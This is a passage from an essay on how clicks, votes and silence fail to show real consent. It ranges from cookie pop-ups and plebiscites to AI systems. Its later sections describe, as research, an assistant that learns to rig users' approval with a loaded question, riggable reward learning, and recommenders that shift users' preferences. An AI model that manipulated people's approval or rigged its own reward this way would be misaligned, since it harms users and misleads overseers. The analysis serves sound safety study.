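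In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken one federal law by taking customers' payment details before telling them the terms of Prime. He left the jury to decide whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple enough, but Amazon settled within days of the trial's opening, before the jury reached a verdict. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) and to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected, but no court found that they had failed to consent.

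The settlement gave automatic refunds to customers who had joined Prime through certain screens and then used no more than three of its benefits in a year. Low use served as a sign that they hadn't wanted Prime, since there was no way to check what they were thinking when they clicked. This is a sensible test because someone who never uses a subscription is more likely to have bought it by accident. But it also refunds some people who joined on purpose and forgot about it, and it denies automatic refunds to some who joined by accident and then got free delivery on every order.

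### Paying to refuse

Some companies offer a clear way to refuse but charge for it. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to either accept advertising based on their personal data or pay about ten euros a month for a version without ads. Critics call this "consent or pay".

Meta relied on a Court of Justice judgment from earlier that year, which said that people who refuse must get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, said in 2024 that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only these two options. It urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the biggest platforms to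 offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative. Meta contested the decision and later agreed to offer EU users a choice of less personalised ads from January 2026.

When a newspaper asks readers to accept tracking or pay 120 euros a year, a click on "accept" shows only that the reader preferred tracking to paying or leaving. It doesn't show whether she would have accepted tracking if refusing had been free. Publishers reasonably argue that somebody has to pay for a newspaper, and that a reader who can choose between money and data has more options than one who can only pay. Whether her consent is valid depends on how hard it would be for her to pay or go elsewhere, and leaving a newspaper is usually easier than leaving the social network where all her relatives post their photographs.

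In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Sites would have to let people refuse with a single click and, after a refusal, wait at least six months before asking again about the same purpose. Browsers would eventually send people's choices automatically, though news publishers could ignore these signals. The proposal addresses hard-to-find refusal buttons and repeated prompts, but it wouldn't determine how much a company may charge people who refuse. The Digital Services Act already restricts dark patterns on online platforms, as *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) points out, but it exempts practices that the GDPR covers, which include most cookie pop-ups.

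### Terms that nobody reads

Even if all of these screens were redesigned, people would still not read the terms behind them. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 university students to join it. Given a "quick join" button, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. About 93% agreed to the terms, which required users to hand over their first-born child. Sophos News noted that most of the students missed this clause. In a later experiment by the same researchers, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that asked for a kidney or another "redundant organ".

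Presumably almost none of the students were willing to give up a child, so the experiment comes close to measuring q, the chance that an unwilling person says yes. For a clause buried in the terms, q was around 0.9. The true figure could be a little lower, because a few students may have spotted the clause and agreed anyway, knowing that no court would enforce it.

It is reasonable to ignore the terms. Nouwens and colleagues calculated that the descriptions of advertising partners alone would take 32 minutes to read on an average site that includes them. Most people assume that the terms are fairly standard and that anything outrageous would be legally unenforceable. Obar argues that service providers share the blame, since they design the buttons that let people skip the policies. A person who accepts standard terms unread may well have agreed to the ordinary things she would expect in them,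 but it is much harder to say that she agreed to a surprising clause, such as one letting the company train AI models on her email.

### After the click

The stored record of consent can also be wrong. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 sites in which 12.3% sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had made any choice.

California law generally lets companies sell a person's data until she opts out. Until 2024 the advertising industry's standard record of her choice was a string of four characters, and many sites still use it. The third character is "Y" if she has opted out and "N" by default. The record therefore looks the same whether she decided not to opt out or never knew she had a choice.

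Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested whether opting out had any effect. In late 2025 their software visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian addresses, first without opting out and then using a browser setting, the sites' own pop-ups, or strings inserted by the researchers. They found that 82.7% of advertisers never received either the old string or its replacement. Opting out by any of these methods only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material, including the invisible images companies use to track visits.

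This doesn't prove that 82.7% of advertisers broke the law, since some could have read the browser setting directly, and Californians who opt out can still lawfully see advertisements. But if opting out changes so little, a low opt-out rate isn't good evidence that people are content, because some may have concluded that opting out makes no difference.

### Opt-outs from AI training

EU copyright law lets companies copy publicly accessible web pages for data mining, which in practice includes training AI models, unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Website owners usually opt out by adding a line to robots.txt, a file of instructions for the programs that collect web pages.

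Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 to find out who had written that line. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech sites. Of the Czech sites that opted out, 78% had a file matching a template that a platform or hosting company uses to opt its customers out by default. The figure was 71% in Slovakia and between 15% and 20% in the other countries.

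Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for small businesses. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. Shopkeepers can change the setting, but about 60% of the Czech shops carried the opt-out and only about 1% had chosen to allow every use. Cloudflare and Squarespace have similar settings that are off by default, and at most 2.1% of their sites used them. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%.

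Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", meaning a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. These numbers therefore don't show that Czech shopkeepers dislike AI more than German ones. We also can't infer what the owners of sites that didn't opt out want. They may be happy for AI companies to use their pages, or they may never have heard of robots.txt. The silence of Simmons's board members counts as consent only because they know that the chairman has asked them something. The copyright rule may permit the copying anyway, but an AI company couldn't honestly say that 96% of Czech site owners had agreed to it.

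The 78% and 71% are probably too high for each country as a whole. Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that excludes sites blocking its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, platform defaults accounted for only 30% of opt-outs. He also didn't survey any owners, so some of the Shoptet merchants may have seen the setting and welcomed it. He notes that it is legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

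### Is privacy consent a fiction?

In *Murky Consent* (2024), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is fictitious. Under the American approach, people count as agreeing when they merely fail to opt out. The European approach requires them to act, but they get requests from thousands of organisations, about uses of data that even experts can't fully foresee. Solove thinks better screens won't solve the problem, because a fair button doesn't help people who have no way to judge the risk.

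In "Murky Consent", Daniel Solove argues that the law should treat most privacy consent as "murky" and give it only limited power. A company that relied on it would have a duty to ask appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and not expose them to unreasonable risk. He doesn't want to abolish consent, because he thinks that letting governments decide every use of data in advance would take too much control away from individuals.

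Companies can reply that many people don't mind. Solove concedes that some gladly trade their data for discounts or free services. In the German experiment, more people accepted than refused when the two buttons were presented fairly, and in the American experiment, four of the forty participants accepted every pop-up and were content with that. Defaults also save effort. Few people want to decide separately about each of the 315 companies listed on a typical British pop-up, and a shopkeeper who dislikes AI training may be grateful that Shoptet dealt with it for her.

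This is a good argument for having defaults, but being willing is not the same as having agreed. The argument supports protective defaults as well as permissive ones, since both save people the trouble of choosing.

Solove's argument is strongest for small, frequent decisions, such as those about cookies, and weaker for rare and important ones, where a company can take the time to ask properly. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI assistants generally be off until users turn them on in messaging apps that encrypt conversations so that only the participants can read them. They add that meaningful consent has to take account of the other people in the conversation and allow people to change their minds.

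Connecting an inbox to an AI assistant is a decision of this kind. A person might make it once in several years, and the company could explain in one sentence, above two buttons of equal size, that it would train models on her email. If the company instead kept the large "Accept" button and the hidden terms, the duties Solove proposes would still limit what it could do after she clicked. It could probably use her email to answer her questions, since she would expect that, but training future models on it would be much harder to defend.

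## Votes and displays of support under pressure or a fixed choice

People usually click "Accept" on a pop-up in private, but someone who raises her hand at a meeting or stands in a cheering crowd has to think about who is watching and what everyone else seems to believe. Even when voters are alone in a booth, someone else has decided what the ballot offers, what happens if the proposal fails, and how much the result will count.

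### When it is costly to object

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) says people falsify their preferences when the position they take in public differs from the one they would take in a secret ballot. In his model, people choose which side to support publicly by weighing the greater rewards of backing a popular side against their dislike of misrepresenting what they believe. They ignore how their choice affects who governs, because one person's support hardly changes that.

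Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a woman privately opposes the government. Supporting either side brings her a reward of 10 times that side's share of public support, and being honest is worth another 4 to her. If S is the share of people who openly oppose the government, she will join them when

10S + 4 > 10(1 − S)

which means when S is above 0.3. If honesty were worth 8 to her, she would join at 10%. This tipping point is her threshold. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's later work, counts thresholds in people, as the smallest number of visible dissidents that would lead someone to reveal that she is one too.

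In a hypothetical office, ten employees all privately object to their manager's plan, but each will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks, and the manager reports that the staff raised no objections. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 1 accepts a job elsewhere, her threshold drops to 0, and she speaks. The other person with a threshold of 1 then speaks, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have objected.

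If the second employee had needed to hear two colleagues object rather than one, only the woman who was leaving would have spoken. A manager who counted objections could therefore have found none, one or ten, although all ten employees disliked the plan in every case.

In one version of Kuran's model, a fifth of the population privately agrees completely with the opposition, yet the government has unanimous public support. He uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995),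 Kuran argued that such surprises will keep happening.

The surprise doesn't prove that Iranians had been hiding their opinions, because many may have changed their minds during 1978. Thresholds are also hard to observe in advance, so it is easy to choose ones afterwards that fit what happened. But even if the model doesn't explain revolutions, it shows why silence is weak evidence of approval when objecting is dangerous.

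The crowds that cheer a revolution are also weak evidence of approval. As the Shah's position worsened, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side. In Kuran's model, the opposition can end up with unanimous support, even from people who privately preferred the old government. Public opposition can be false in the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls someone telling him that he would be great for a job and adding, "Of course I'm voting against you."

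Long silence may eventually change private opinion as well. Living Economics points out that someone who has never heard anyone argue for educating women equally may not think of the idea. A secret ballot would then show sincere support for the old arrangement, and the problem would be that people had not formed their opinions independently, rather than that they could not refuse.

### The Austrian plebiscite of 1938

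German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938, and a law passed the next day made the country part of the German Reich. On 10 April the new government held a vote asking Austrians whether they approved, and the official result was 99.7% in favour.

The ballot paper had a large circle for "yes" in the middle and a smaller one for "no" at the side. Voters gave one answer on both the union with Germany and Hitler's list of parliamentary candidates, so they could not approve one and reject the other. The government had barred Jews and many political opponents from voting, and the police had arrested thousands of people. The American journalist William Shirer visited a polling station in Vienna where slits in the booths let Nazi officials see how people voted. He wrote that most people in country districts voted in the open.

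The 99.7% yes vote is as hard to interpret as the 92% acceptance of the email window. If every willing person and 99% of unwilling people voted yes, then 70% of voters were willing. If 99.5% of unwilling people voted yes, only 40% of voters were willing.

Many Austrians wanted union with Germany, and the historian Evan Burr Bukey has found a good deal of real enthusiasm for it. A fair vote might have gone the same way. But people's willingness doesn't make the plebiscite valid consent, because the government would have won it whatever Austrians wanted.

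Hitler had also prevented an earlier vote. Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, had called a plebiscite on independence for 13 March but cancelled it under threat of invasion. His plebiscite would have been slanted too. He set the voting age at 24, which excluded many young Nazis, and planned to supply only "yes" ballots, so opponents would have had to bring their own. He might well have won comfortably. Austria could then have recorded large majorities both for and against independence within a month.

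Pollsters who want to measure how popular an authoritarian leader is need methods that hide each person's answer.

### A take-it-or-leave-it choice

A fixed choice, like fear, can make a voter approve something she doesn't much want. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one party, the agenda setter, makes a proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it.

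Suppose a voter wants her town to spend 50 on its schools. The school board wants to spend as much as possible, and if its proposal fails, spending will fall to 20. She dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and 20 is 30 below what she wants, so she will accept anything under 80. The board proposes 79, and she votes yes.

The most she will accept is just under twice her ideal minus the fallback, or 100 − fallback.

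| Spending if the proposal fails | Most the voter will accept |
|---|---|
| 45 | just under 55 |
| 35 | just under 65 |
| 20 | just under 80 |
| 0 | just under 100 |

The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more the board can get her to approve. If the board also chose the fallback, it would set it at zero.

The same thing happens when voters disagree. Suppose five people's ideal budgets are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If they must choose between 79 and 20, the last three vote for 79, and it passes 3 to 2. A budget of 50 would beat 79 by 4 to 1, but the board doesn't have to put 50 on the ballot.

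Researchers could test the theory in Oregon, which changed its fallback for school budgets in 1987. Before then, a school district that lost a vote on its operating budget often had a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

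A setter who can make several proposals in a row may do even better. Suppose three people have 30 each, the setter has 10, and each proposal needs two of the three votes.

| | A | B | C | Setter | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 0 | 32 | 1 | 67 | B and C |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | A and C |

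Each person has voted yes twice and gained from each proposal she voted for, but together they have given away almost everything. These three voters look only one step ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in its model, the setter gets her favourite outcome even when voters think further ahead and she can't commit to future proposals, as long as there is a rich enough range of policies to choose from. Dividing up money is one of the cases it covers. Real legislatures have rules about who may propose what and how often, so a real chairman will usually have less power than this.

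The vote for 79 is valid, but it shows only that the voter prefers 79 to 20. She knew what both options were, and nobody would have punished her for voting no, so the board may spend 79. But it would be wrong to announce that she wants a budget of 79, because she preferred 50 and nobody asked her about that figure.

A bad alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. Consent is more doubtful when whoever asks for it made the alternative worse in order to get it. If the board had cut the fallback from 45 to 20 just before the vote, and had no right to do so, its proposal would look more like a threat. The same goes for a company that shuts down the version of its assistant without email access and then points out that most users chose to connect their inboxes. Much depends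 on what users were entitled to beforehand, and people will disagree about that.

Someone has to decide which options go on the ballot, because a town can't vote on every possible budget. Even a choice between only two options gives voters more say than having no choice.

### Copying visible support

Early votes can influence later ones when people can see them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on an unnamed news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments a single up vote and others a single down vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

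A planted positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. That is a relative increase, so if 5 readers in 100 would otherwise have voted it up, about 6.6 would after seeing the planted vote. The effect built up, raising the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, better writing can't explain the difference.

Readers tended to correct planted negative votes, so these didn't have the opposite effect. Planted votes also changed turnout, not only opinions. A planted vote in either direction brought out more voters, and because people on the site mostly voted up, the extra turnout raised scores. The herding also varied by topic and depended on whether the visible votes came from readers' friends or their enemies. A company that planted a few favourable early reviews of its assistant might therefore get a large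 effect, a small one, or none.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes an experiment in which 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. This let the songs' popularity develop independently in each world.

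The eight worlds produced different hits, so popularity did not depend only on the songs. Social influence widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

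In a follow-up with 12,207 new participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested the effect of false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, because people downloaded songs that seemed popular. But the best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall when the counts were false. A faked consensus can start a trend but fail to sustain it if people dislike what is being promoted.

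Copying other people is often sensible, since a busy person can learn something from their choices. Someone who downloads a song because a thousand others liked it has still validly chosen to have it. But adding up such choices can be misleading. A thousand downloads by people who were each watching the others may provide little more information than the first fifty. Partly for this reason, many countries forbid publishing exit polls until voting has finished.

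People also don't care much about free songs or votes on comments, so the experiments don't show that seeing a large number on a screen would change a voter's mind about abortion.

### What did the voters authorise?

A politician who wins an election often claims a mandate for everything in her manifesto. The claim can be false even if every vote was free and well informed. Suppose two parties, Red and Blue, disagree on three issues, and each of five voters chooses the party she agrees with on most of them.

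| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Housing | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| B | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| C | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| D | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| E | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

In an election with five voters, the Red party can beat the Blue party 3 to 2 even though three voters prefer Blue's policy on taxes, three prefer its policy on schools, and three prefer its policy on housing. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian scholar Moisey Ostrogorski. Red may govern, because the election was held to choose who governs, but it can't claim that the voters endorsed its housing policy.

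In *No Treason, Vol. VI* (1870), the American lawyer and abolitionist Lysander Spooner went much further, arguing that voting doesn't show that anyone consents to the government. He says that a vote could bind only the people who cast it, and that perhaps a tenth, or even a twentieth, of the population could vote in the early decades of the United States. Nearly all adult citizens can vote now, so that part of his argument is dated.

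Spooner's better argument is that voting may be self-defence. A man lives under a government that will tax and command him whether or not he votes. Other people are using the ballot to decide how it will treat him, and he may be able to protect himself by voting. Spooner compares him to a man forced into a battle, who fights to stay alive. Nobody would infer from the fighting that he had agreed to the war. Under the channel conditions, the man's vote expresses a choice between candidates but not a view on whether there should be a government, because abstaining wouldn't free him from its taxes and commands.

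Spooner also objects to the secret ballot, because nobody can show who agreed to what. Secrecy is the main protection against the fear that Kuran describes, and it makes the vote total much better evidence of what people want, but it leaves no record of any individual's permission.

The usual reply is that a government doesn't need everybody's consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe it to them to do the same. Simmons doubts that this covers most citizens, because people who merely receive the benefits of living in a country haven't taken part in the way that his baseball players, who are bound by the umpire's decisions, take part in a game.

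The philosopher Thomas Christiano explains, without appealing to benefits, how a law can bind someone who voted against it. People who share a territory need common laws but disagree about what those laws should be. Everyone's judgement is fallible and leans towards their own interests, so the fair solution is to give each person an equal say. A dissenter who then ignores the result is treating her own judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. The argument doesn't explain very well why she has to decide together with these neighbours rather than some others.

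If Christiano is right, Spooner's conclusion can be false even if his premise is true. The losers in an election haven't consented to the winner's laws, but they may still have to obey them because the procedure was fair. Anyone who relies on this argument has to show that votes were equal and that opponents could campaign and try again later, none of which was true of the Austrian plebiscite.

This reply is strongest where a group can make only one decision for everybody, such as setting a road's speed limit. But a company can connect some people's inboxes and leave the rest alone, so even if 90% of users favoured email access in a properly run vote, the company would have no right to read the email of the other 10%.

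### Facebook's turnout rule

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its terms and privacy policy. According to a letter from the privacy group EPIC, a proposal went to a vote if 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

Facebook held three votes on its rules. Ortutay (2009) reported in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* that nearly three-quarters of voters in the first supported the new rules. In June 2012, Facebook announced that 297,883 of 342,632 voters wanted to keep the old rules. The last vote, in December 2012, was on proposals that included ending the votes. Schrage (2012) reported for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of 668,872 people had voted to keep the existing documents.

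| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 of 200 million (0.3%) | nearly 75% for the new rules | adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 of over 900 million (0.04%) | 87% for the old rules | adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 of over 1 billion (0.07%) | 88% for the old rules | adopted the new rules |

Each time, turnout fell far short of 30% and Facebook adopted the documents it had proposed. It treated a favourable advisory vote as a reason to go ahead, but also went ahead when the vote was unfavourable. Researchers were calling the process "democracy theatre" before the first vote had finished, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

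Facebook had a fair point about turnout. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted in December 2012, and people who objected had more reason to take part, so the 88% doesn't show that most users were against the changes. Facebook also stated the rule in advance, and says it told people about the vote by email and in their news feeds. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Elliot Schrage (2012) argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged people to send many comments rather than good ones.

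But the low turnout doesn't show that the other billion people agreed, either. Many of them probably never noticed the vote. The number of voters needed for a binding result had also risen as the site grew, from about 60 million in 2009, or 100 times the actual turnout, to 300 million in December 2012, about 450 times the actual turnout. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that growth had meanwhile made it easier to collect 7,000 comments, so users could easily force a vote that they had almost no chance of winning.

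A turnout threshold in effect counts every non-voter for whichever side wins by default. Facebook could have made its new rules take effect only if 30% of users voted and most of those voters approved. All three proposals would then have failed with the same votes, including the one that most voters wanted.

In Italy, a referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of the electorate votes, so politicians and others who want to keep the law often campaign for people to stay at home. In June 2025, most of those who voted supported all five proposals on the ballot, on employment and citizenship, but turnout was only about 30%, so the laws stayed as they were. Some of the other 70% had stayed away to defend the laws, while others had abstained for unrelated reasons.

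## Models of AI systems that learn from people they can influence

Facebook's managers chose their turnout rule, and Romer and Rosenthal's school board chose its budget. An AI system trained to win approval can come to slant the conditions under which people give it without anyone choosing this, because training reinforces whatever behavior has scored well.

### A loaded question

Suppose a company lets its assistant connect a user's inbox only after the user says yes, and the assistant scores 10 points for each inbox it connects. If it asks a neutral question, only the 30% of users who are willing say yes. If it asks a loaded question, 95% say yes, including all the willing users. Connecting the inbox is worth +10 to a willing user and −10 to anyone else.

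| | Neutral question | Loaded question |
|---|---|---|
| Willing users who say yes | 30% | 30% |
| Unwilling users who say yes | 0% | 65% |
| Assistant's expected score | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Average value to users | 0.30 × 10 = +3 | 0.30 × 10 − 0.65 × 10 = −3.5 |

The loaded question more than triples the score and leaves the average user worse off, even though the assistant always follows the rule that it must get a yes first.

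A training program that tries both questions will keep the loaded one, as a product team comparing windows would. It needs neither an intent to deceive nor any representation of what users believe. It could also raise the score by changing the information, for example by leaving out the clause about training, or by changing the user through a month of remarks about email. Or it could improve the feature until 95% of people really wanted it. Each of these gives the same score of 9.5, so training will tend to settle on whichever is easiest.

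Some researchers define intention without referring to a human-like mind. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. The loaded question meets this requirement, since its wording affects the answer and the answer affects the score, but meeting the requirement isn't enough to prove intent.

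The company could add the value to users, weighted by λ, to the assistant's score. The neutral question would then score 3 + 3λ and the loaded one 9.5 − 3.5λ, so the neutral question would score higher when λ is above 1. However, the company would have to know how much users gained or lost, and if it asked them whether they were glad, the assistant could influence that answer too.

Another solution is to make permission depend on something that the assistant's wording can't change.

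### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that have to learn their goal while already acting on it. A goal is a reward function, R, which gives a score to every complete history, h, of what the agent did and observed. A learning process, ρ, is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the possible reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). Averaging the reward functions with those probabilities gives the expected reward function:

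e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, summed over all R

The agent's plan for choosing actions is its policy, π, and its initial beliefs about the world are ξ. The learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the average

Σ P(h | π, ξ) e(h), summed over all h

is the same for every policy. If the agent can change this average by acting differently, the process is riggable.

The assistant's process is riggable because its wording largely decides the answer it is supposed to find out, namely what it may do. Suppose a yes selects the goal "connect", which gives 10 for connecting the inbox, and a no selects "hold back", which gives −10 for connecting it and 0 for leaving it alone. The average goal is then 0.30 "connect" + 0.70 "hold back" if the assistant asks the neutral question, and 0.95 "connect" + 0.05 "hold back" if it asks the loaded one.

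A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but can't alter. Formally, there must be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each goal in each possible world, μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all μ

This means that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

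Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and treats the answer as final. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is decided by a separate coin toss, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the two answers may differ and the child's choice of parent then determines which one counts.

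Suppose a confusing question got a yes from 30% of users, as the neutral question did, but only from unwilling ones. If the assistant couldn't tell in advance who was willing, switching to the confusing question wouldn't change the average goal, so a choice between the two questions would count as unriggable. The value to users would still fall from +3 to −3. A company therefore can't show that a new question is fair just by showing that it didn't change the acceptance rate.

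Riggable processes can also reward wasteful behaviour. If the child loses a point for asking the mother, whatever the right career is, the child still asks her, because that scores 9 and asking the father scores 1. Riggable processes can reward ignorance too. In one experiment, a simulated agent could collect money, stand next to a parent to ask for advice, or pick up a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its learning process gave the two careers equal probability, so the money was worth half of its full 10 points. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking. A company does something similar if it doesn't ask its users because it expects them to refuse, and relies on their silence instead.

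To remove the incentive, Armstrong and colleagues make the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes on a note an hour from now can gain by forging the note. Forging it achieves nothing if the agent must instead pursue the goal somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

Similarly, the company could allow the assistant to connect an inbox only if the user would have said yes to the neutral question. The loaded question would still get a yes from 95% of users, but the assistant could connect inboxes for only 30%, so both questions would score 3. This removes the incentive to ask the loaded question, but being willing isn't the same as consenting, so the company would still have to ask the neutral question. It might as well write that question itself and stop the assistant from changing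 it.

The method is seriously limited because developers usually want to be able to correct a system after they start it. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to give up some of their ability to correct the system or accept some risk of rigging. Fixing the wording also doesn't prevent influence in the month before the question is asked, when the assistant could change how the user will answer even the most neutral question.

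### Which preferences should count?

If an AI system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide which of that person's preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob, whose recommender system can choose whether to show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

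Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores zero and the system shows him conspiracy theories for three rounds.

| Whose judgement counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

If each round is judged by his preferences at the time, the system should convert him whenever it has at least three rounds, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. If his final preferences are used instead, one round is enough, because the objection no longer counts.

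His initial preferences protect him here only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and if he lost interest, it would revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving someone's initial preferences can also mean changing him. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it once he is one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he is miserable.

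Existing training methods loosely resemble these three choices. Recommenders trained on long-run clicks count current preferences. RLHF for chatbots mostly counts final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. A developer who learns a person's preferences once and then trains a system on that fixed record counts initial preferences.

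The same numbers that describe a recommender turning someone into a conspiracy theorist could describe a teacher whose lessons make a boy love the violin after he had hated it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. Any reason to discount the conspiracy theorist's opinions but not the boy's therefore has to come from outside the model.

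Designers can't avoid the problem by limiting how far ahead a system plans, either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, a system that counts current preferences will always influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher long-run average afterwards, because the later gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing from changing someone for later, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust afterwards.

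They also examine five other rules, none of which works everywhere.

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have developed without the system | It can't aim to improve on that development, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Satisfy current preferences, but never change how they develop | It often permits only doing nothing |
| Plan one step ahead | It still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
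| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Someone has to choose, and satisfying those preferences may still change them |
| Act only in ways that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction | It permits only inaction for Bob |

The paper itself proposes the last rule and describes it as very cautious. When the rule permits only inaction, the paper suggests that designers consider whether to build the system at all.

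These examples are simple enough to prove that each rule can fail, but they can't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also lets Bob rate conspiracy theories but not directly rate being turned into someone who likes them, which Carroll and colleagues accept as a limitation. People often consent to being changed, for example when they start therapy or sign up for violin lessons. Asking Bob beforehand wouldn't show which version of him was right, but it would affect whether the recommender had his permission.

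### Penalising changes in preference

A designer can let a system influence people but penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. They scored the system's recommendations against users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, giving each a third of the weight. The researchers used random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

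The table shows the results when the researchers trained the recommender with full knowledge of how users' preferences change.

| Recommendations judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
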